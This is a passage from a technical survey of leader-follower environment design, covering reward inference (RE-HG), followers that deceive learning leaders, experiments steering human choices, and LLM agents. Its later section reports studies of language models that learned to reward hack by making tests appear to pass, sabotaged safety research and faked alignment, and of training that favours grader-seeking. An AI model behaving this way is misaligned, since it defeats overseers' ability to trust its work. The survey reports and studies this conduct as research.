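without changing the optimal policy. Whatever the follower gains on its way into a state, it pays back at the next step, so over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains. This *potential-based shaping* changes the follower's value function from $V_F(s)$ to $V_F(s)-\Phi(s)$.

Suppose the robot at the junction can try a gate, which is open with probability $\theta$. An open gate leads to a fast lane where the robot earns 5, and a closed one sends it to a slow lane where it earns 3. The task then ends. With $\gamma_F=0.9$ and $\theta=0.5$, trying the gate is worth $0.9\times4=3.6$. If the robot's other route is also worth 3.6, a Boltzmann robot tries the gate half the time. Now suppose we add a potential of 4 in the fast lane and 0 elsewhere. Under the shaped reward, the robot earns 1.8 for trying the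 gate, 1 in the fast lane and 3 in the slow lane. Trying the gate is still worth $1.8+0.9\times2=3.6$, so the robot behaves exactly as before.

This ambiguity is harmless for an agent improving its own policy in a fixed environment. Shaping lowers every action value in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so an ordinary policy gradient does not change.

The leader, however, wants to know what the robot will do if the gate is open more often. As $\theta$ increases, the value of trying the gate rises at the rate $0.9\times(5-3)=1.8$ under the true reward but changes at the rate $0.9\times(1-3)=-1.8$ under the shaped reward. A leader that has inferred the shaped reward and wants the robot to use the gate would therefore keep the gate closed more often, which would drive the robot away.

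In general, the error that shaping adds to $\nabla_\theta Q_F(s,b)$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_F^{\,t+1}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\,\nabla_\theta\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,b_t)\right],$$

which enters the influence term directly. Since $\Phi$ is arbitrary, so is the error. Only a constant potential does no harm. It shifts every state's value equally, and the changes in the transition probabilities add up to zero.

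### Evidence from a changing environment

A leader can resolve the ambiguity by moving the gate. At $\theta=0.7$, trying the gate is worth 3.96 under the true reward but only 3.24 under the shaped one. With $\beta=0.5$, the robot would try it 67% of the time under the true reward and 33% under the shaped one. The shaped reward matched the robot's behaviour only because it had the old transition probabilities built in.

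Kusaka and colleagues turned this observation into a method, Reward-Estimated Hypergradient (RE-HG), in November 2026. A leader that follows its hypergradient uphill already changes the transitions in every round, so each round gives new evidence about the learner's reward. RE-HG infers a reward in each round, combines the estimates and puts the result into BC-HG's formula.

The theory assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known *features*, $r_F(s,b)=\langle\omega^*,\phi(s,b)\rangle$, such as distance travelled or time spent in the picking area. The leader has to find the weights $\omega^*$. For configuration $k$, let $\psi_k(s,b)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the follower can expect after taking $b$ in $s$. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of $\psi_k$ across the follower's actions, averaged over the states it visits. If a change in the weights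 raises the value of all actions in a state equally, it has no variance across actions, so $\Sigma_k$ maps it to zero and behaviour cannot reveal it. The weights $\omega_k$ that IRL finds therefore satisfy

$$\Sigma_k(\omega_k-\omega^*)=0,$$

and may differ from the true weights in any direction that $\Sigma_k$ maps to zero. To combine $K$ rounds, RE-HG solves

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\Sigma_k\Big)\,\bar\omega=\sum_{k=1}^K\Sigma_k\,\omega_k.$$

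An error in the recovered reward can remain only if no configuration reveals it. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the recovered reward is correct up to a constant if the summed matrix has rank $d$, or rank $d-1$ when some combination of features gives the same reward everywhere.

Four Rooms illustrates this *rank condition*. With a separate feature for each combination of its 104 states and four actions, the leader has 416 weights to find. One configuration reveals at most three differences between actions per state, or 312. The remaining 104 correspond to one potential per state. A second configuration can in principle reveal these, apart from the harmless constant, if its transitions differ in the right ways.

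The condition is stronger than a leader needs. In the gate example, the leader only needs to know how much the fast lane is worth compared with the slow one. Potentials in parts of the building that $\theta$ never affects would leave the reward uncertain, but the hypergradient would still be correct.

With limited data, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_k$ that should be zero come out small but nonzero. Dividing by them turns noise into large errors in the weights. RE-HG therefore sets eigenvalues below a threshold to zero and the rest to one, so each round contributes only in the directions where its data are informative. Kusaka and colleagues observed in experiments that this *eigenvalue truncation* also keeps the estimated reward small, but they did not prove it.

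They also prove that noisy estimates converge to the right weights, but the algorithm as run does not quite meet the proof's conditions. It estimates both $\Sigma_k$ and $\omega_k$ from the same batch of data, so the errors in the two are related. A version of the proof that covers a leader choosing its configurations as it goes requires either separate data for the two estimates or an estimate of $\Sigma_k$ based on the previous round's reward.

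The leader no longer needs the follower's reward or value function. It does not need $\beta$ either, because behaviour and the influence term depend only on the ratio $r_F/\beta$, which RE-HG estimates as a single quantity. The leader still needs the right features, the follower's discount factor and either the transition probabilities or a simulator. After each reward estimate, RE-HG computes the policy that a follower with that reward would learn and runs this *surrogate follower* in the simulator. For drivers on a real road, building such a simulator may be harder than observing the drivers.

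### Small tests of the estimated reward

Kusaka and colleagues built a two-state test to isolate the shaping error. The follower's true reward is zero everywhere, so it takes its two actions equally often whatever the leader does. The leader controls a transition probability $\theta$, which starts at 0.25 and should end at 0.5. The leader's initial estimate of the follower's reward is wrong, drawn at random around 1.5 for two of the four state-action pairs and around 0 for the others. A leader that kept this estimate settled on the wrong $\theta$, because it calculated that it could influence the follower when it could not. With RE-HG, the estimated reward shrank to zero and $\theta$ reached 0.5. The task is purely diagnostic, since the leader's reward depends on how evenly its own surrogate follower chooses.

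A more realistic test used a three-state game much like the one in which Kudo and colleagues tested BC-HG. Over three runs, RE-HG did about as well as a leader that knew the follower's reward and the transitions, and far better than the naive gradient. The estimated reward correlated only weakly with the true one, but the hypergradient pointed in nearly the right direction. The errors in the estimated reward were mostly in situations the follower rarely met, which hardly affect the hypergradient.

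In the same game, Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with a 2021 method by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, which fits one reward to the pooled data from all environments. The two methods ended with similar payoffs over three seeds. RE-HG combines separate estimates round by round, so the leader does not have to store all its old data and refit the reward to it.

### The eight-zone building

The largest test uses a building with two corridors and six offices, where the leader sets 16 numbers for insulation and airflow. The follower runs four heating and cooling units. It gives one office a weight of 30 and no other zone more than 8. That office has no unit of its own, so the follower can change the temperature there only through the heat that flows between the office and the corridor.

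The table gives the leader's final payoff, with the standard deviation over five seeds where Kusaka and colleagues report it. The "exact" leaders have access to the follower's true reward and the transitions.

| Leader's method | Payoff |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 ± 0.9 |
| Naive gradient | −153.2 |
| Exact gradient, influence term scaled down | −155.3 to −154.2 |
| Exact gradient, best retuned step size | −170.5 ± 14.1 |
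| Exact gradient rescaled to length 1, best step size | −171.1 ± 14.7 |

With the correct hypergradient, the leader did worse than if it had ignored the follower's response. The follower's uneven weights make its reward very steep, so the exact gradient reached a size of around 1,000, nearly all of it from the influence term. Rescaling such a gradient shortens the step but does not change its direction, so the costs of insulation and airflow still had almost no effect on the leader's direction, and it ended in a poor local optimum. RE-HG's estimated rewards were much flatter, and its gradients had a size of around 10, small enough for the direct term to affect the step.

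RE-HG succeeded here even though its gradient is less accurate than the exact gradient, which is correct by construction. Kusaka and colleagues measure RE-HG's accuracy by how closely its direction matches that of the exact gradient. But on a steep, uneven surface, even an exact gradient can poorly predict the result of a longer step, and RE-HG's errors happened to smooth that surface. When they lowered the office's weight to 20 or 10, the exact gradient did much better, which supports this explanation.

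Shrinking the whole influence term did not reproduce the effect of truncation. Multiplying it by factors between 0.03 and 0.5 only brought the exact gradient to roughly the naive gradient's level. Truncation removes only the poorly supported directions of the term. A leader that knew the true reward might get a similar benefit by starting its calculations with a larger $\beta$, but Kusaka and colleagues did not report testing this.

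Combining estimates from many configurations mattered. A leader that ran IRL only once, at the beginning, recovered a reward so steep that its gradients reached about 10 million, and the leader did much worse than RE-HG.

### Wrong features and imperfect followers

Kusaka and colleagues then broke the method's assumptions one at a time in the same building.

| Change to the task | RE-HG's payoff |
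|---|---|
| None | −129.6 |
| Features omit interactions between zones that the true reward contains | −129.5 to −128.4 |
| Two irrelevant features added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant features added | −130.9 |
| Three least informative weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| Follower stops its planning calculation after 30 rounds | −127.6 |
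| Follower stops its planning calculation after 12 rounds | −127.9 |
| Follower makes 95% of the best correction | −123.3 |
| Follower makes 65% of the best correction | −99.7 |

The tests with altered followers used three seeds each. For the feature tests, the paper gives the number of seeds as five in the text but three in the caption of the learning curves.

Fixing the three largest weights at their *true* values did more damage than any of the errors. These weights make up about 80% of the follower's total weight on temperature, and fixing them kept RE-HG from flattening them. This fits the idea that RE-HG gained from the flattening rather than from precise knowledge of the reward.

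The followers that stopped planning early, which Kusaka and colleagues call myopic, were a mild test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the 12-round follower's policy and its best response started at 0.34 but averaged only 0.04 over training. The under-reactive followers stayed between 0.15 and 0.66 away throughout. The leader's payoff rose as these followers reacted less, probably because the leader puts 50 times as much weight on the units' effort as the follower does and so benefits when the follower uses its units less. The exact leader earned only about −153 with the same followers, but it wrongly assumed that they were best responding, whereas RE-HG fitted its reward to what they actually did.

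All these tests used a building where knowing the true reward was a disadvantage. RE-HG kept working there under imperfect conditions, but the tests cannot show how much the same errors would hurt performance in a task where an accurate hypergradient helps. Testing those errors in the versions with a lower weight on the important office would have been more demanding. No theorem covers these cases either. HPGD's convergence theorem allows for a follower slightly short of its best response, but RE-HG's identification result assumes an exact one.

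### Probing the follower on purpose

A leader using RE-HG chooses each configuration to increase its own payoff, so anything it learns about the follower is a by-product. It could also choose configurations to learn about the follower, as Zhang and Parkes proposed in their early work on environment design. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, work out how to do this in one-round games that the players repeat.

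They start from the idea that a leader with a fixed policy may never learn enough about the follower's goals. Suppose the leader plays $a_1$ and $a_2$ with equal probability. A follower with $\beta=0.5$ sees only these probabilities and plays $b_1$ and $b_2$ equally often. The follower may prefer $b_1$ by 1 when the leader plays $a_1$ and $b_2$ by 1 when the leader plays $a_2$, or the other way round. The leader cannot tell which is true by collecting more data from the same mixture. If the leader earns 1 whenever the follower plays $b_1$, committing to the right action earns it 0.88 per round on average, and committing to the wrong one earns it 0.12. Playing only $a_1$ for a few rounds would make it fairly clear which action is right.

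Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can happen whichever policy the leader fixes. In some games, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss falls below a certain constant, however many observations it has.

Their algorithm begins with a warm-up, in which the leader plays a varied set of policies calculated in advance. It then repeatedly fits the reward weights that make the observed choices most likely and plays the policy expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. With $K$ observations after the warm-up, the leader's loss is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. They also prove that no adaptive method can improve on this dependence on $K$ in the hardest games.

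The warm-up that the theorem requires can be impractically long. Its length contains the factor $e^{2S/\beta}$, where $S$ bounds the size of the reward weights. With $S=1$, this factor is about 55 for $\beta=0.5$ and about 485 million for $\beta=0.1$. It grows as $\beta$ shrinks because a follower that nearly always takes its preferred action seldom takes the actions that would reveal how close its preferences are. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none at all, but then the theorem does not apply.

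In a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers choose patrols and a poacher responds, active probing matched or beat every alternative across 50 random seeds. Some alternatives learned from play at an equilibrium that a real leader would not know in advance. The method does not yet extend to games with several steps, where the leader would also have to steer the follower into informative states.

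### Followers that act as if they had other goals

Active probing and RE-HG both assume that the follower's behaviour reflects its real reward. A follower that cares what the leader will do later may earn more by behaving as if it had a different reward. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) introduced a basic model of this, in which a follower consistently imitates another *type*, meaning another complete set of payoffs. The leader then learns the best strategy against the imitated type instead of the follower's real one.

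In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) give an example with one guard and two targets. The defender is the leader and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. A successful attack earns the attacker 3 at target A and 1 at target B, and a failed one earns it nothing. If the defender learns these payoffs, it guards A 75% of the time and B 25%. Either target then earns the attacker 0.75 on average. The attacker chooses A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

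If the attacker instead behaves throughout the learning phase as if both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to guard them equally. The attacker again attacks A, but now earns 1.5, and the defender loses 0.5. An attacker that really valued the targets equally would be indifferent between them and could also attack A, so the defender sees nothing suspicious. After the learning phase, the attacker therefore gives up no payoff to keep up the disguise.

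Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker free to imitate any type of attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play its *maximin strategy*, the one with the highest payoff against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated that strategy without observing the attacker, so it gains nothing by learning. The result does not count either side's payoffs during the learning phase, which matter less the longer the two interact afterwards.

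In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to all finite one-round games. A follower can make the leader learn a given outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower pretends it would answer other commitments in ways that hurt the leader, so the desired outcome looks like the best available. Birmpas and colleagues also show how to compute the most profitable false payoffs efficiently.

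The follower can gain a lot by misrepresenting its payoffs. In one example from Birmpas and colleagues, the leader earns 1 if both players choose their first action and 0 otherwise. The follower's first action earns it 1 if the leader plays its second action and 0 otherwise, while the follower's second action always earns it, say, 0.1. If the follower is honest, the leader plays its first action 90% of the time and earns 0.9, while the follower earns 0.1. If the follower acts as if its second action were worth 1, the leader can no longer profit from its first action, and the follower can then earn 1 while the leader earns nothing. The false game has several solutions that are equally good for the leader, but Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can remove this ambiguity by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its payoff.

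Better reward inference would not protect a leader from a follower that always acts on a false reward, because that follower produces the same records as an honest follower with that reward. RE-HG would recover the false reward even with unlimited data and the rank condition satisfied. A leader that infers no rewards and only learns which of its actions give it the highest reward can also be manipulated. In the case Yu and Chen studied, the follower fixes its response to each leader action in advance, and so controls how valuable each action appears to the leader.

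A follower can deceive the leader only if it looks beyond the current configuration, which the simulated followers in the building did not do. It must also know something about the leader. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes a patient follower that first explores the leader's payoffs and then exploits what it has found.

### What a leader can do about deception

Gan and colleagues respond by having the leader announce how it will use what it learns. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker either values A at 3 or values both targets at 1. It can commit to guarding A 75% of the time and B 25% if the attacker behaves like the first type, and A 50% and B 49% if it behaves like the second. An attacker of the first type that imitates the second must then attack B to keep up its disguise, and earns only 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest. Against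 an attacker that really values the targets equally, leaving 1% of the guarding time unused lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01.

For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for choosing all these responses together. It maximises the worst-case ratio of the defender's payoff to what the defender would earn if the attacker were honest, and it makes honesty the attacker's best choice. They also propose a simpler rule for an infinite or unknown list. When the attacker is indifferent between targets, the defender randomly chooses which one to nudge it towards, so an attacker imitating another type can no longer be sure of getting the target it wants.

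In simulations averaged over at least 50 runs, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception when the types were random. The loss became large when the list of types always included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type could then gain by posing as that attacker. The optimal policy recovered most of this loss. A leader that can rule out some types beforehand is therefore less vulnerable to deception. Outside security games, finding the best counter-policy is NP-hard in general, and *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* reports that approximating it is also NP-hard.

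By a result economists have long known as the *No Learning Theorem*, a seller who faces the same patient buyer repeatedly cannot earn more by changing the price over time than by charging the best fixed price. Suppose the buyer values an item at either 10 or 4, with equal probability. A fixed price of 10 earns the seller 5 per round on average. If the seller instead starts at 10 and drops to 4 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 10 will refuse once and pay 4 from then on.

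Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, argue that pricing is an exception. They study repeated one-round games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which the follower is fully strategic and values the future as much as the leader does. The probability that the leader can gain from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. Pricing likely differs because all buyers want a lower price, whereas followers in random games want different things from the leader and may benefit from revealing their type.

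The leader must commit to its whole plan beforehand, including how it will use what it learns. Without this commitment, a follower may hold back because it fears the leader will demand more later. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The result also concerns the leader's average payoff across follower types, and assumes the leader knows how likely each type is. Computing the best plan is NP-hard, but in simulations Albert and colleagues got good results from a simpler plan in which the leader learns for a few rounds and then exploits what it has learned.

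In many settings, the follower also sacrifices something in every round to keep up a disguise. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a game in which both players contribute towards a target that only the follower knows. Each is penalized for its own contribution and for any shortfall. In one version, the leader contributes a fifth of what it believes the target is. If the target is 1, the follower would like the leader to believe it is 5, because the leader would then meet the whole target alone.

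To keep up that belief, the follower would have to act as if its target were 5, which would add far more to its cost than it saved. Without noise, the follower's best consistent pretence is a target of about 1.15. This lowers its own cost from 0.320 to 0.308 per round and raises the leader's from 0.400 to 0.414. In the guard example, by contrast, the attacker lost nothing by pretending and doubled its payoff.

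Güçlü and colleagues give the follower a total budget $C_T$ for its squared departures from honest play over $T$ rounds. Even with the best learning rule, the leader's worst-case total loss from not knowing the target is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,\,T\}\},$$

and a simple rule achieves this. Ignoring constants, a leader facing an honest follower loses about 9 in total over 10,000 rounds. With a budget of 100, the follower can raise this to about 100, which is still only 0.01 per round. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the loss per round never disappears. A little manipulation can even help a leader whose learning rule is biased, because the follower's exaggeration may push the estimate back towards the truth, but as the budget grows further it starts to hurt the leader again.

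## Experiments on people and on language models

The simulated followers in the tests above mostly maximised a fixed reward and finished adapting before the leader moved again. People do neither reliably, and no experimenter can edit how they learn. A leader steering people therefore has to treat them as black-box followers who are still learning.

### Steering people with the timing of rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a model of the follower to data instead of assuming a formula for it. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a leader, which they call the adversary, to steer it. Finally, they used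 the leader on new participants, while the first network tracked each participant's choices and passed its memory to the leader.

Training the leader against a model made the experiment feasible. For the first task, the researchers tried leaders trained for 100,000 to 900,000 iterations. The 157 people who then faced the chosen leader made fewer than 16,000 choices in total.

In that task, a participant chooses between two squares 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned one cent. Before each choice, the leader decides which squares, if any, will pay. The leader's goal is to get the participant to choose one particular square, the target, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square.

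In the theory, the two squares are tied, because always choosing either one would earn 25 cents. A Boltzmann follower that valued them equally would split its choices evenly. Any bias must therefore come from how people learn during the experiment, which makes the experiment closer to opponent shaping than to the hypergradient.

Participants see only the outcome of the square they chose, so they don't notice a reward on the other one. In simulations, the leader began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated participant strongly preferred the target, the leader used up the other square's rewards on trials when the participant was unlikely to choose it. It also began to reward the target only some of the time, saving the remaining rewards for when the participant strayed.

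The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network that the leader trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly arise because the people who supplied the training data differed from those who took the test.

Steering depended heavily on a good model of the learner. Another leader learned to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. This leader achieved 73.4% against simulated Q-learners but only 58.1% against the network fitted to people. The leader trained for people achieved 55.2% against Q-learners.

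The same method worked in two other tasks, where the leader had different levers.

| Task | What the leader sets | Participants facing the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | which squares pay on each trial | 157 | 70% chose the target, against an expected 50% |
| Go/no-go | the order of the signals | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | how much to repay in each round | 209 and 155, for two different goals | each leader came closer to its goal than random repayment did |

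In the go/no-go task, participants press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one, over 350 trials. The leader's goal was to make them err. It controlled the order of the signals but not how often each appeared, and it received no information about the participant's responses. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, where people make more errors, but spread them out, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. Participants made two extra errors over the 350 trials, which is a small effect. This may be an underestimate, because the analysis left out everyone with 32 or more errors, and a successful leader pushes people towards that limit.

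The trust game is a Markov game. In each of ten rounds, a participant receives 20 units and invests some of them, the experimenter triples the investment, and the leader decides what share to pay back. One leader's objective was to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. The other leader's objective was for both sides to end up with equal earnings. When someone invested 10 units, it typically returned about a third of the tripled 30, which left each side with about 20. It repaid more in early rounds to encourage larger investments.

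Both leaders did significantly better at their own goals than a trustee that repaid at random. Random repayment is a weak baseline, since someone without a model could think of repaying well early on and nothing at the end.

### A competition between models and intuition

The two-squares task came from an open competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The competition was meant to test whether a quantitative model of learning would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixes all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, which responds to the participant's choices. The rules allow about $6\times10^{46}$ static schedules, far too many to test on people, but an entrant with a model can search them by computer.

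Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with a Q-learner as the follower. They compared schedules optimised for Q-learning with schedules optimised for CATIE, a model that combines several human tendencies, such as inertia and sensitivity to trends. They also tried a simple schedule that puts the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. The table shows how often the follower chose the target, as a share of all choices.

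| Schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for Q-learning, the correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE, the wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| Simple rule of thumb | 55% | not tested |

A leader with the wrong model did worse than a leader with no model. Adapting to the follower's choices did not help the leader with the wrong model, because it misread what those choices implied.

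A schedule based on CATIE worked best when the learners were people instead of the Q-learner. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published the competition's results in 2025, after more than 3,000 people had taken part. According to *Beyond intuition* (2025), Technion UK's statement about the paper, the CATIE-based schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

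That ranking can hold only for the static schedules, because an entry based on intuition won the dynamic track and beat every schedule in the competition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winner, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). Its designers started from the idea that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern, and had no mathematical model of the learner. RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and later returns to shorter intervals. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target.

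The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. One version reached 70.4%, beating the best static schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points (95% CI), and the other reached 69.2%, beating it by 2 to 7 points (95% CI). These differences imply that the best static schedule reached about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, an article from the same team, reports that the team's own static schedule, also based on intuition, reached roughly 64% and was not significantly different from the best one.

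The method based on the best learner model therefore beat the best intuitive method by about one percentage point on the static track, but an intuitive method won the dynamic track. CATIE's advantage over intuitive schedules is presumably an advantage over those schedules as a group. RaCaS also did as well as the trained adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which reached 70% in the same task with different participants. A model still has an advantage where nobody has a good intuition, and it can be applied to new tasks without a new idea for each one.

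It is unclear why RaCaS worked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. But RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, mostly by placing them on trials where the participant was committed to the target or by delaying them until the end. Participants who tried the other option often found nothing, so they experienced the target as more rewarding. An ordinary reward learner would have come to prefer it too. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate regularity from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A useful comparison would be a schedule that hides rewards in the same way but rewards the target at irregular intervals.

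Favoring the target cost the participants a little money. They earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the rest.

The average participant had no regret as the regret theorems measure it, because always choosing one option would also have earned 25 cents. With only two actions, having no regret limits the leader to its commitment value. That limit does not protect participants here, because if a leader committed to paying both options equally often and ties were broken in its favor, they would choose the target every time.

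The two-squares experiments lasted 100 choices and had low stakes, since participants were paid a fixed 40 cents plus a cent per reward. The results show that a leader can bias people who have little reason to investigate, but not how long the bias would last or whether it would survive if participants knew that someone was trying to steer them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes a way to detect steering from outside, using a model of choice with four internal units, small enough for an auditor to interpret.

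### Incentives for a language model agent

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-option task and the trust game from the human experiments to test how language models respond to manipulation. Wang (2026) applies the leader-follower framework more directly in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*. An agent built on a language model has to decide how much of the earlier conversation to keep, how detailed its prompt should be and how freely to use tools. These choices affect both the quality of the answer and its cost in tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for.

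The leader in this system does not make those choices. In each turn, it sets a quality target $q$ and a subsidy $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the resources. The follower's assumed objective is

$$U_F = w_Q\,Q - w_C\,(1-\alpha)\,T - w_G\,\max(q-Q,\,0),$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the answer, $T$ its cost in tokens, and the three $w$'s are fixed weights. With a subsidy of 0.5, an extra 300 tokens count as only 150 in the follower's objective, so it has more reason to spend them. The target works in the opposite way to a discount, by penalising the follower for saving tokens at the expense of quality.

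Wang trained the follower to imitate examples rather than to maximise this objective. Each example pairs a situation, a target and a subsidy with a choice of resources, and the labels are heuristic preferences, not observed best responses. Wang then froze the follower and trained the leader against it by reinforcement learning. Dezfouli and colleagues used a similar method, but their frozen model stood in for people, and they then tested on people. In Wang's system the frozen model is itself the follower, so no independent learner ever responds to the incentives.

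The leader's simulator was also inaccurate. In a comparison of 630 records, real answers used 347 tokens on average, while the simulator predicted 827. Real and simulated quality were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.028). An early version of the policies learned in simulation chose resource levels that Wang considered unsafe in 99.3% of cases, and a later version did so in 79.7%. A repair step now moves every choice into a fixed range that had worked in real tests. This range excludes every level considered unsafe, so the rate of unsafe choices necessarily fell to zero.

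The main experiment compared five strategies on real calls to a language model, with 60 turns each. The selected controller used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4% fewer than the 704 used by a conservative baseline. A second language model judged quality, scoring the controller 0.894 and the baseline 0.899. The difference was not statistically significant, but Wang points out that this does not establish that the answers were equally good. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the incentives, because the experiment did not include the same controller without the repair step.

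Wang proves four results, all of them conditional:

- A best choice exists for the leader in each turn if both objectives are continuous and ties go the leader's way.
- The follower's response changes gradually with the incentives if its objective is strongly concave, the equivalent of strong convexity for a follower that maximises. The objective above has a kink where quality meets the target, so the result does not apply to it directly.
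- The repair step costs the leader at most an amount proportional to how far it moves the follower's choice, if the leader's payoff varies smoothly enough. This covers a single turn and not the effects on later ones.
- If real and simulated payoffs differ by at most $\delta$ for every policy considered, the leader's shortfall from its best policy grows by at most $2\delta$ when it moves from the simulator to real use.

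Wang did not estimate $\delta$ or the other constants, and the correlations are too weak to suggest that $\delta$ is small. So the token saving is an experimental result, and the theorems do not guarantee that it will recur.

### Changing what a model trains on

Developers of language models also practise environment design when they keep the training algorithm fixed and change the tasks or the instructions. The follower is the model in training, and it does learn. Unlike the warehouse designer, these developers could have changed the algorithm. In all the studies below, the researchers chose a change by judgement, trained the model and looked at the result, without calculating a hypergradient.

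In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in real training, for example by making tests appear to pass. The model also began to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers changed the instructions during training to present the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

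Changing the instructions did not change the rewards, and the model cheated in both versions. The two versions differed in how the model behaved outside the training tasks, so a leader that measured its payoff only on those tasks would have seen little difference between them. The bi-level problem covers a single MDP, so it has no term for behavior outside the training tasks.

Changing the tasks can work in the same indirect way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training on realistic scenarios that target good traits, such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, improved a model's behaviour on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* with open models and their own training tasks, since OpenAI's were not public. On GPT-OSS-20B, the traits improved in areas that the training had left out, and the model's behaviour worsened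 less when prompts told it to play a hostile character. The effects were much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. A leader therefore cannot assume that a configuration that works on one follower will work on another.

Varying the training tasks may have the side effect of encouraging reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to achieve. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments,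 such as reward-seeking.

More varied training tasks could favor reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds. With ten kinds of task, training can reinforce such a trick in about 100 rounds, and with 100 kinds, in about ten. In both cases, it can reinforce working out what the grader rewards in all 1,000 rounds. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

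Evidence from trained models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions were more likely to choose what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compare amounts of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

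If the prediction is right, a leader that changes the environment often faces a tradeoff. RE-HG needs varied configurations to infer what the follower values, but a follower as flexible as a language model might use the same variety to infer what the leader values, and then behave like the deceptive followers in the theory of hidden goals.

### Field use

Neither these studies nor those by Kudo and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues steered a learner in a working warehouse, building or road network. Wang came closest to field use by running the controller alongside real agent sessions and recording its recommendations without letting them affect the agents. This test confirmed that the software ran and stayed within its limits, but it could not measure any savings.

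A replay of past sessions showed that the controller would have allowed too little tool use in 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed tools, a problem the main experiment had not detected. A correction cut this share to 1.0% but also reduced the estimated token savings from 47.2% to 34.9%.

For people, the closest field evidence concerns nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. The two figures are not directly comparable because RaCaS controlled every reward in the task, while most nudges do not control when a person receives a reward. A leader outside the laboratory will seldom have that much control, and the people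 it wants to steer can usually see more than one outcome at a time or walk away.
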